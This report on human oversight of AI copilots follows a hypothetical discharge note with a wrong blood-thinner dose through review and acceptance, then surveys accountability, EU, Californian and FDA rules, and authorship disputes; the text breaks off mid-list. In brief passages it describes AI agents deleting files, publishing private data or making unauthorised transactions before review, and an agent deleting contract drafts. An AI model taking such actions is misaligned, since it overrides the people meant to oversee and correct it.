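# Human Oversight of AI Copilots: Assistants, Co-Creators or Accountable Decision-Makers

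## How a copilot's suggestion becomes a person's act

An AI copilot works with a person on a task, proposing content or actions for them to accept, edit or reject. It might complete a programmer's line of code, or draft a patient's notes for a doctor, a clause for a lawyer or an email reply for an office worker. A proposal is a suggestion until it takes effect. Acceptance is the user's act of letting it take effect, whether or not they have examined it first.

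People disagree about three questions concerning copilots. The first is what role a copilot plays. It might be an assistant, whose output does nothing until a person with real discretion adopts it, a co-creator that shapes the substance of the work, or in practice the decision-maker, because its output settles what happens. The second is whether a person must review the output, and what the review has to involve to be worth anything. The third is who should answer for a suggestion that a user accepts and that turns out to be wrong. Someone has to, but it is far from obvious who. The answers to all three depend heavily on what happens after a suggestion appears and before it takes effect, so it helps to follow one suggestion through the whole process.

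### One suggestion, from request to harm

Suppose a patient is going home after a week in hospital with a blood clot in her leg. She takes the blood thinner apixaban, 10 mg twice a day for the first seven days and 5 mg twice a day after that. A nurse must give her a discharge note, which tells her, her pharmacist and her family doctor what she should take. He presses a button in the hospital's record system to request a draft.

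Next, the copilot generates its suggestion with a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. In the hospital workflow behind *Actionable Feedback* (2026), the model takes in the patient's notes from before discharge and drafts a summary, which a clinician reviews and edits into the final version. Copilots for programmers work in much the same way. According to GitHub's *Application card* for code suggestions in GitHub Copilot, the best-known product of this kind, the software gathers the code around the cursor and snippets from other open files into a prompt, sends it to a model, and formats the answer for the screen. The notes of the patient on apixaban contain both doses. The model uses the older one, and the draft tells her to keep taking 10 mg.

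When the draft appears on the nurse's screen, the wrong dose looks no different from the correct date of birth. He may check the draft against the medication chart, skim it for tone, or not read it, and he can sign the note in every case. GitHub assigns responsibility for this check to the user in the card for its own product: "Users are responsible for reviewing and validating suggestions before accepting them". People also tend to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence in front of them shows it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias.

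The clinician accepts the draft note by signing it. Editing it first would not necessarily have made it safer, since *Actionable Feedback* warns that clinicians' edits can add new errors, or information that the patient's notes do not support. The note takes effect when the pharmacy fills the prescription and the patient takes the tablets. A check after acceptance still counts as human review if it comes soon enough to undo the suggestion. A pharmacist who notices the flaw that afternoon can ring the ward to have it corrected, but if nobody notices until the patient comes back with a bleed, it is too late for any review.

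Wrong doses do turn up in drafts like this one. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses clinicians' feedback on tools that write medical notes for them, and the complaints about medication include incorrect dosages, misspelled drug names and invented details. These complaints don't show how often errors occur, but a review of hospital AI projects, *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reports a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted notes, of which 18% left something out, 11.5% contained invented material, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. The reviewers caution that small samples like this cannot give a universal error rate.

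The drafts are also decent on the whole. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025, one of each pair by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The total scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. A nurse checking such a draft will find most of it fine, which leaves him poorly prepared to notice an error.

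### Seconds, minutes, hours

The discharge note is a full draft. Copilots can also offer inline completions or act as agents, and these three forms differ in what the user sees and when.

Inline completion offers a few words or lines within seconds. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the manual for the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code, describes dimmed "ghost text" that appears at the cursor while the programmer types. The programmer can accept all of it, accept part of it, or dismiss it by continuing to type. Typing triggers the suggestion, so the programmer makes no separate request. The programmer can examine and accept a suggestion within a second or two, and it is usually short enough to read at a glance. GitHub can fairly promise that no code changes without a deliberate act by the user, but it cannot promise that the user read the suggestion before accepting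 it.

A copilot that writes a full draft gives the user pages of finished-looking text within seconds or minutes. Gerry Tsoukalas, who studies information systems at Boston University, describes an office example in *From Tools to Teammates* (2026). After a client meeting, Morgan Stanley's Debrief tool writes up notes, lists the action items and drafts a follow-up email, which the financial adviser edits, sends and is accountable for. Such drafts appeal to users because they save time. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a rehabilitation setting where the median time to complete a discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10. But nine of the 11 summaries in a safety sample contained at least one error that a therapist had to check, so some of the 13 minutes saved should be spent reading the drafts.

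An agent works through the many steps of a task alone and then reports back, perhaps hours later and with changes to many files. GitHub sells one called Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot cloud agent*, the agent takes a task from a user, studies the code, makes a plan, writes changes, runs tests in its own temporary environment and hands over a summary. All its changes sit on a branch, a line of work separate from the main version of the program. The agent cannot write to the main version directly, which stays unchanged until somebody merges the two. This in effect keeps the old order of stages, with display, examination and acceptance before effect, but the user now has a much larger suggestion to examine.

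Many agents have no such barrier. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list actions that agents may take before anyone reviews them, including deleting files, making private data public and carrying out unauthorised financial transactions. A user who then reviews the agent's report is reading about something that has already happened. If the hospital's agent writes the discharge note, sends the prescription to the pharmacy and only then informs the nurse, the prescription for the 10 mg dose has left the hospital before he sees it.

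The technology's progress is easiest to see in coding. At the launch in 2021, the product page archived as GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer* reported that Copilot could fill in the missing body of a single Python function correctly 43% of the time on the first try, and 57% of the time when given ten tries. By 2026, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists background jobs including fixing bugs, adding features and resolving conflicts between different people's changes. GitHub is describing its own product, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who criticize how companies now deploy agents, describe the same shift from single answers to long chains of action. They add that the output arrives faster than users can meaningfully review it.

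### Where the word comes from

The copilot metaphor and criticism of it both predate GitHub Copilot. *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (Litt, 2025) recalls a 1992 talk in which the computer scientist Mark Weiser attacked the idea of the computer as a virtual copilot that calls out "collision, go right and down!" Weiser wanted a cockpit that would make the pilot aware enough of surrounding traffic not to need such a warning. The name reached a mass market on 29 June 2021, when GitHub announced a preview of its "AI pair programmer" in *Introducing GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2021). On the product page, GitHub told programmers "You're the pilot" and "you're always in charge", and also that they used the code at their own risk.

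Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, both of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, give the fullest account of what the word "copilot" implies. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2024), they take it to mean a partner that works under human direction, converses fluently, has some agency of its own, brings a definite set of skills, and can monitor the situation or take over tasks as a backup. Their main point is that "the co-pilot is not the pilot". The pilot makes the critical decisions, assigns and withdraws the copilot's tasks, and has ultimate responsibility for the flight. They note that machines can be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses, and they do not claim that human control always gives better results. In their view, this hierarchy makes explicit which party people will hold accountable.

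Aviation law supports them on the captain's role. Under § 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and is the final authority over it. But the comparison fails for the first officer. Since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), a first officer at a US airline has had to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, and a separate rating for the type of aircraft. First officers are also accountable for what they do. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew 150 miles past their destination, apparently because they were busy with their laptops. The FAA revoked the licences of both the captain and the first officer, as ABC News reported in *FAA Revokes Northwest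 Pilots' Licenses* (2009).

An AI copilot has no licence to lose. A regulator can force a faulty product off the market, but the loss then falls on the company that sells it. So the copilot metaphor gives the user a captain's responsibility but no second trained person to share it. The lessons that Sellen and Horvitz draw from aviation concern people who are bad at watching for rare events, lose track of the situation before they have to take over, lose their skills, and trust the system too much. Nearly all the evidence comes from autopilots and other automatic controls, so "autopilot" would probably have been a better name for predicting how users will behave. The only evidence from human copilots is the Tenerife disaster of 1977, where junior crew were reluctant to challenge their captain.

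### Who answers for the wrong dose

"Responsible" has several meanings, and the discharge note shows how they differ. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Whether the nurse is morally responsible depends partly on whether he had the medication chart to hand and the time to open it. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The nurse's ward manager and the body that licenses nurses can both ask him why he signed. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and a patient with a serious bleed may well seek compensation from the hospital or the company behind the software rather than from the nurse.

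Small changes to the case give different answers. If the nurse had compared the draft with the chart, but the chart was wrong because a doctor had forgotten to update it, he would still have to explain himself, but it would be hard to blame him. If he had signed without reading the draft and the pharmacist had caught the dose in time, he would deserve blame for sending out a dangerous note, although the patient would have no injury to compensate. The hospital might have to pay for a bleed even if everyone on the ward had behaved reasonably.

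The European Union's AI Act supplies the usual terms for the organisations involved. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The nurse, as an employee, works under the hospital's authority, whereas a doctor who runs her own practice and buys the same tool would be a deployer. A hospital that builds a drafting tool and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

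None of this helps much if nobody can tell afterwards where the dose came from. Tsoukalas observes that copilots make it harder to see what influenced a decision, though they do not remove responsibility for it. He recommends that for weightier decisions organisations record what the AI recommended, what the person changed and why. Software teams that use GitHub's agent get part of this record automatically. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each change and the person who started the task as co-author, with a link to the session log. A discharge note, by contrast, may carry one signature, and unless the hospital has kept the draft, its records will show only that the nurse wrote 10 mg.

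## Where assistance ends and decision-making begins

The model's draft determined the dose, although the nurse formally chose it by signing the discharge note, which only he could do. He would have signed a note for 5 mg just as readily, and the patient took 10 mg because the model had produced that number. A colleague who used the same software but compared every draft with the medication chart would have corrected the dose, and the patient would have gone home with the right instructions.

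The same copilot can be an assistant on one ward, where a nurse's judgement determines the dose, and a decision-maker on another, where the software's draft determines it, regardless of what its maker calls it. One way to tell the two roles apart is to imagine that the copilot had made a bad suggestion instead of a good one, with everything else about the case unchanged. If the bad suggestion would also have taken effect, the copilot's output is determining the outcome. The role therefore depends on how the product is used, and it can differ between parts of a single suggestion. For example, a copilot may only assist with the dose, which the nurse always checks, but decide the date of the follow-up appointment, which the nurse never checks.

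### Four tests

Nobody can rerun a patient's discharge with a different draft, so people have to judge from what they can observe. Four things are especially useful.

The most basic distinction between assisting and deciding is who can make the result take effect. Software that sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy determines the outcome unless someone steps in soon enough to undo it. Software that has to wait for a person may be an assistant, but the wait doesn't guarantee this, because a nurse who has the only button for sending a prescription may press it without reading what the software wrote.

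How often the person departs from the copilot's output also matters. A lawyer who rewrites half the clauses her copilot drafts is plainly using her own judgement. If she has changed nothing in a year, it is harder to tell whether she is, because the copilot may simply draft well.

A reviewer also needs other information to check the output against. The nurse had the medication chart, and a second summary by the same model from the same notes would not have helped much, since it could have repeated the same mistake. A bank clerk who sees only the word "refuse" has nothing to compare it with.

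Finally, departing from the output may take time, require a form, annoy a supervisor, or expose the person to blame if their own choice turns out badly. If accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written justification, even a well-informed person with full authority will tend to accept.

A system that takes actions nobody can undo in time is a decision-maker, and the other tests hardly matter. Otherwise, it remains an assistant only if a person has something to check its output against and can reject that output without too much difficulty. How often that person departs from the system's recommendations is ambiguous evidence of whether they use this freedom.

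### Assistant, arbiter, manager

When workers describe their jobs, they emphasize the consequences of departing from an AI system's output. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had each used a workplace AI system for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking and lending, and five formed a "management" group, which ranged from two crew members at a chain, whose work a scheduling system assigned, to a recruiting director. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who issued the decision that mattered, who could contest it, who had to explain it, and who bore the consequences.

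"Human Oversight of AI Copilots" identifies three roles for AI systems, including assistant in healthcare and arbiter in finance. The healthcare systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies on scans, and the doctor made the final call. In finance, automated underwriting software approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the decision to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They judged from experience that the software had missed something, but it gave them few ways to record the circumstances or change the result.

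In the third role, manager, everyone is expected to follow the system's output. The recruiting director could in principle choose any candidate, but once the system had recommended one, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Lee and colleagues class a system that only recommends as a manager when the organisation expects people to follow its recommendations and justify any departure from them. With an assistant, overriding the output is an ordinary part of the job. This distinction is close to the cost test, and it explains how a system that never commits anything can still be the decision-maker.

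Arbiters and managers both decide outcomes, but a manager relies on people to carry out its decisions, and sometimes they don't. One crew member said staff followed the scheduling system for a while after somebody came to check on them, then went back to doing what they preferred. The researchers worry most about what they call accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers still answer for outcomes after the authority has moved to the system. This was most visible among the bankers.

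Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each role is. The examples of each role came mainly from one line of work, so, as the researchers acknowledge, some of the differences between assistants and arbiters may reflect differences between medicine and banking. The doctors' systems are classed as assistants largely because the doctors described them that way. One radiologist said that humans "make the final call", which may well be true, but the study did not measure how often he disagreed with the software.

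### When a score is already a decision

Legislators and courts need a firmer line between assistance and decision-making because systems that make decisions bring extra legal duties. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this wording in 2023. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of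 cases in which such decisions are allowed.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, largely stops companies from getting around the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process and calling the rest preparation. SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders a score predicting whether someone will repay. A lender turned down a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

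The court disagreed. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The court held that "decision" includes the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. As for the effect, the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played "a determining role" in whether people got credit, producing it was itself an automated decision. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions to calculate scores lawfully.

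The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to applicants. The bank would have to, but usually could not because it lacked the information. The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were in much the same position with their customers.

The court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision, even though the bank had the power to commit the result, because the bank rarely departed from the score. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rested on a factual finding about lenders' behaviour. A court might treat the same score differently if a lender often lent to people with low scores after looking at their payslips. The court set no percentage for how often lenders must follow a score before it counts as a decision. It also did not examine whether bank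 staff had other information or had to justify lending against the score.

The reasoning could apply to the provider of a copilot whose customers almost always follow its advice on, for example, which applicants to interview. It would not apply to a copilot that completes lines of code, because such a tool does not evaluate people.

### California's "human involvement"

In California, whether a tool counts as "automated decisionmaking technology" depends partly on what the human does. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, define the term as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making (CPPA, 2026). A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

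Human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Someone who only clicks "approve" does not meet these requirements, even if their job title makes them the decision-maker. Spellcheckers, calculators and spreadsheets fall outside the definition of automated decision-making technology, provided that they do not replace human decision-making. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that this condition prevents businesses from escaping the rules by building an automatic decision into a spreadsheet.

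Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply with California's privacy regulations on its use from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. The business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, let them opt out, and explain on request how it reached a result about them. *California's Updated Privacy Regulations*, by the law firm Barclay Damon, lists exceptions to the opt-out, including one that applies when people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

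An earlier draft of the rules, the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decision-making, which could have included many copilots that never act alone. After public comments, the agency narrowed the definition to uses without any human involvement. It said the change would simplify matters for businesses and bring California closer to other jurisdictions, and that it might revisit the definition later.

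The final version covers authority and information well and requires an actual review, whereas SCHUFA depended on a pattern of outcomes. But the final version does not mention the consequences a reviewer may face for departing from the AI's recommendation. The recruiting director whose colleagues expect him to follow the recommendation appears to satisfy all three requirements if he understands it, analyses it alongside the applications and has the authority to choose someone else, however hard his team makes it to disagree. A bank clerk with the same authority who glances at a score and moves on does not satisfy them, though a regulator would struggle to distinguish the two by their signatures.

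### The AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act draws its own line between assistance and decision-making. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking students' work. These uses bring duties that include human oversight under Article 14. As adopted in 2024, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

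To qualify, the system must be meant for one of four kinds of work. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. It may improve work a person has already done, for instance by polishing the language of a finished report. It may detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's mark that is out of line with her usual marking, so long as it does not replace or influence her assessment without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

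A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants by their predicted performance therefore cannot use the exemption, even if the recruiter ignores half its rankings.

The weakness of Article 6(3) is that it depends on what the provider intends, and the provider assesses and documents this before the product goes on sale. Preparatory work can easily settle an outcome. If a copilot's summary of an application leaves out five years of relevant experience, and the recruiter reads only the summary, the omission may decide who gets an interview. The CJEU recognised this danger under the GDPR when it refused to treat SCHUFA's score as a mere "preparatory act", because that would have let companies get round Article 22. A provider might therefore validly claim the AI Act's exemption on the day of sale, yet be making decisions under the GDPR once customers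 come to rely on the product.

### Can the clinician check the reasoning?

In American medicine, the line between assistance and decision-making determines whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Under Criterion 4, it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

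Criterion 4 makes the test of other information a design requirement. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language what data the software needs, how its makers developed and validated the algorithm, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data.

The 2022 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, ruled out time-critical advice on two grounds. The agency held that such software failed Criterion 3 because it directs a clinician's judgement rather than supporting it, and Criterion 4 because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency based this on automation bias, which it said increases when there is no time to consider other information. It also thought the bias more likely when software offers a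 single answer instead of a list. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment therefore failed Criterion 3, as did software that gave a risk score.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency moved the time-critical limit from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. The 2022 text already had the limit under both, so the agency in effect only removed it from Criterion 3. The National Law Review noticed that the 6 January version still contained a stray sentence applying the limit under Criterion 3, which the 29 January version no longer has. In practice, software for urgent decisions is still a device. According to Covington, the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

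The treatment of single recommendations changed more. The FDA still reads Criterion 3 as excluding them, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may now suggest a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, or predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that predicts this risk over the next 24 hours remains under the agency's oversight.

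The guidance mentions discharge papers as an example of output that can meet Criterion 3. For the apixaban note, the harder question would be Criterion 4, especially whether the nurse could trace the 10 mg to the entry it came from. But a product can pass this test and still determine the outcome every day. Criterion 4 concerns whether clinicians are able to review a recommendation, and the nurse was able to because he had the chart, but he did not open it.

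### Hard cases

Autocomplete can be an assistant for one line of code and a decision-maker for the next. The programmer chooses whether to accept each suggestion, and she can reject it by typing on. She usually knows what she meant to write, so she can compare the suggestion with that. But suppose she is calling an encryption library she has never used, and the suggestion fills in a setting she does not understand. She still has the authority to reject it, and doing so is just as easy, but she has nothing to check the setting against unless she stops to read the documentation. If she accepts it without doing so, the copilot has decided how the program protects its data.

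An agent that changes files before anyone reviews the changes seems to sit at the other extreme. Suppose a lawyer tells an agent to tidy a folder of old contracts, and it merges duplicates and deletes drafts it judges out of date. The agent decides which drafts to delete, but whether that decision is final depends on what happens next. If the law firm keeps every earlier version, and a paralegal reviews the changes that evening and can restore anything, the agent's changes are effectively proposals that took effect a few hours early. If the deleted drafts are gone for good, or a colleague has already sent a client the wrong version, the paralegal is reviewing a decision that can no longer be fully undone.

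An agent's changes also become harder to reverse the longer they stand. Reversing one change on Monday is easy, but by Friday other people may have built a dozen edits on top of it. This is a good reason to keep an agent's work separate until someone accepts it, as GitHub does with its branches. If an agent handled rental applications in California and sent out refusals without human involvement, from January 2027 its user would have to notify applicants and let them opt out or appeal to a human.

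The most difficult case is emergency department triage software whose scores nurses follow 99% of the time. The software rates how urgently each patient needs care, and a nurse confirms or changes the rating. Its legal classification is fairly straightforward and does not depend on how the nurses behave. The FDA would probably consider the software time-critical and therefore a device. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and scoring a patient's health from personal data looks like profiling, which would rule out the exemption.

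Nurses who follow the score 99% of the time are not necessarily a formality. Three departments could each see 10,000 patients and follow the score at that rate, yet differ greatly in what their nurses contribute. The invented figures below show how.

| Department | Wrong scores | Wrong scores overridden | Correct scores overridden | Wrong scores that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
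| B | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |

In department A, the software is wrong in one case in a hundred and the nurses catch every error, so it is a very good assistant. In department B, it is wrong in ten cases in a hundred and the nurses miss nine of those ten errors. In department C, the nurses override one score in a hundred more or less at random, so nearly every error gets through. The software is the decision-maker in both B and C, at least in the cases where it matters who decides.

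If *e* is the share of scores that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong scores that nurses override, and *f* the share of correct scores that they override, the departure rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. An acceptance rate gives only the total. To know who is deciding, the hospital needs *c*, which it cannot calculate from the total without knowing how often the software is wrong.

A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence by itself. It was stronger evidence in SCHUFA because the German court had also found that the score normally determined whether the lender would offer a contract, which is a finding about cause as well as agreement. The rate still matters in department A. A patient who waits four hours because of a low score may want to know how the software arrived at it, and that is reasonable however good the nurses are. Following a score almost every time may be enough to treat it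 as the decision when explaining decisions to the people they affect, but it is not enough to judge whether the nurses are a real safeguard.

A hospital could find out more by having nurses rate a sample of patients before they see the score. If their ratings already match the score 99% of the time, the software mostly confirms their judgment. If the ratings match 80% of the time beforehand and 99% afterwards, nurses are changing their ratings in about one case in five, and the hospital should check whether those changes were right.

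## The argument that co-created work needs human review

A copilot can shape a piece of work without deciding anything about it. Suppose a lawyer asks a copilot to draft a supply contract. She argues with it over the termination clause, rewrites the payment terms, and reads every line before sending the contract to her client. She makes the decisions, but the copilot supplies the order of the clauses and a cap on damages that she had not thought of and is glad to keep. The copilot is therefore a co-creator, a contributor that shapes the substance of the work. Calling it a co-creator does not settle who is responsible for the contract if the cap turns out to be void.

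### Contributing, getting credit and answering

Someone who works alone usually does the work, gets the credit and answers for the result. A novelist writes her book, has her name on the cover and can be sued if she libels someone. In groups, different people often hold these roles. A ghostwriter may write most of a memoir and get no credit, and a minister answers in parliament for a report that other people wrote.

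Disputes about AI often confuse the roles. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on Danish television that he had not written his autobiography himself, because he had used AI. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, objects that an author is the person who can answer for a text, and need not be its only origin. This is a good account of accountability, but it stretches the word "author". Thorborg could answer for every claim in a book about his own life even if a model had written all of it, but his readers might still want to know that a model wrote it.

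In August 2026, OpenAI deliberately separated responsibility from authorship. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from an unreleased model. Staff helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness, but it refuses to claim human authorship because the model generated the arguments. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, a mathematician who opposes AI authorship, quotes a colleague's complaint that OpenAI was taking "all responsibility and no credit". Crediting the model also advertises it, so OpenAI's position is less modest than it sounds.

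### Degrees of co-creation

*Engaging the many‑hands problem of generative‑AI outputs* (Khosrowi, Finn and Clark, 2024) offers the fullest method for judging who counts as a co-creator, called collective-centered creation. On this view, a group normally produces an AI-assisted work, and the group can include the user, the model, and the people whose work the model was trained on. Each member deserves credit according to the nature and significance of their contribution.

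One way to judge a contribution is to ask what the output would have looked like without it, and whether someone else would have supplied the same thing. Other factors are how precisely the contributor could steer the result, how original the contribution was, and how much time and effort it took, which for a model means computation. Leadership and independence also matter. Leadership means pursuing a specific intention, and independence means working without detailed instructions. A model can have some independence but no leadership, because it has no intentions. All these features count for less when the contribution is less direct. Developers make every output possible but rarely shape a particular one, so they usually are not co-creators. No single feature is enough, and there is no fixed threshold.

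Two of their examples show how much the human contribution can vary. Jake types "cat on a mat" into an image generator and picks one of the four pictures it returns. He had no particular composition or style in mind and would have been happy with any result. Jill, an experienced artist, wants a picture of a polluted ocean in the palm of a hand. She starts from her own sketch, poses the hand, and refines her prompts until the picture matches what she imagined. Jill deserves most of the credit for her picture because the software was close to a mere tool, whereas the software deserves more credit than Jake for the cat picture.

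A person can have control without using it, provided they would have stepped in successfully if the output had been wrong. By this standard too, the nurse who signed the discharge note without reading it had very little control over the dose.

Khosrowi and colleagues argue that refusing credit to software needs a justification. Suppose Jake uses an image generator to make a picture of a cat. If he had asked a friend, Jana, to sketch it instead, everyone would credit her, and the software did much the same thing. One answer is that credit can win Jana commissions and encourage her to draw more, but it does neither for an image generator. Readers who want to know where the picture came from need an accurate record of what the software did, which Jake can supply without calling it an artist.

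They also ask who is responsible if Jake enters an innocent prompt and gets racist images. It seems wrong to blame him for what appears on his screen. But if he publishes the images, it is fair to ask him why, however little he contributed to them.

### What authorship rules reward

American copyright law has long assumed that authors are human, as Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) notes. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office applied that assumption to generative AI and concluded that prompts alone generally give users too little control over the output to make them its authors. A person can still claim copyright in the parts she wrote and in her creative editing or arrangement of the output. The lawyer could perhaps claim the payment terms she rewrote, but not the damages clause she left unchanged.

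In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named his AI system as its sole author. The judges held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, but they did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

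Proving who contributed what may be harder than agreeing on the principle. Florian Koempel, a copyright scholar whose work appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Koempel on AI, Authorship and Attribution* (2026), finds it difficult to establish what the human created when a musician has gone back to the AI repeatedly. Writers, publishers, AI companies and platforms may each hold part of the answer, and possibly nobody holds all of it. Even a perfect record would not settle who is responsible for the work, since the discharge note would be just as dangerous if nobody owned its copyright.

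Academic publishers instead base their argument on responsibility. Most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars AI tools as authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many leading computer science journals, requires each author to be an identifiable human who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for everything in the paper. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) defends the same position for systems that can do research independently, arguing that scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose what the systems contributed, and answer questions about the results.

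A reader of Silicon Reckoner suggested a compromise in which an AI could be a co-author while the humans took responsibility for its share. There is a partial precedent in ACM's policy of allowing papers to list authors who died before publication and so cannot answer questions about the work. But those authors must have met the authorship criteria while they were alive, and an AI would never have met them. Readers who saw an AI listed as a co-author would know that it had contributed, but they still wouldn't know whom to ask about its share.

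### The dispute in mathematics

Mathematicians had to confront these questions quickly. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

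The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, June 2026) states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not go to automated systems. It adds that human authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments and for citing earlier work. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Quanta reported that Anthropic nevertheless lists its model Claude as the author of papers, while OpenAI signs as a company.

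Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they thought an AI that had produced a valid proof could deserve authorship. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether humans, AI or both make the discoveries. Harris, who defends the declaration, calls its stance on authorship political and denies that it follows from a universal concept of an author. Physicists have openly decided who counts as an author. Silicon Reckoner describes a 1988 policy at a Stanford particle detector that made every physicist in the collaboration an author of its physics papers and added the engineers to the first one.

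In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compares OpenAI's signature to that of the ATLAS Collaboration, which listed nearly 3,000 people at the end of its Higgs boson paper. Fortnow thinks OpenAI should list its staff too, and name someone to handle legal questions. He also imagines a researcher who writes a paper by email with a student, then learns that the student was mostly passing the messages to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The student should come off the paper, but it would feel strange for the researcher to publish as its only author. The difficulty is about credit, but the researcher would also be the only person left to answer for the paper, including the half that came from ChatGPT.

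### The argument in five premises

The case for reviewing co-created work does not depend on who gets the credit. It runs as follows:

1. The copilot shapes the substance of the work.
2. Some of its errors are not visible on the surface.
3. The copilot cannot answer for those errors.
4. Whoever releases the work must be able to answer for it.
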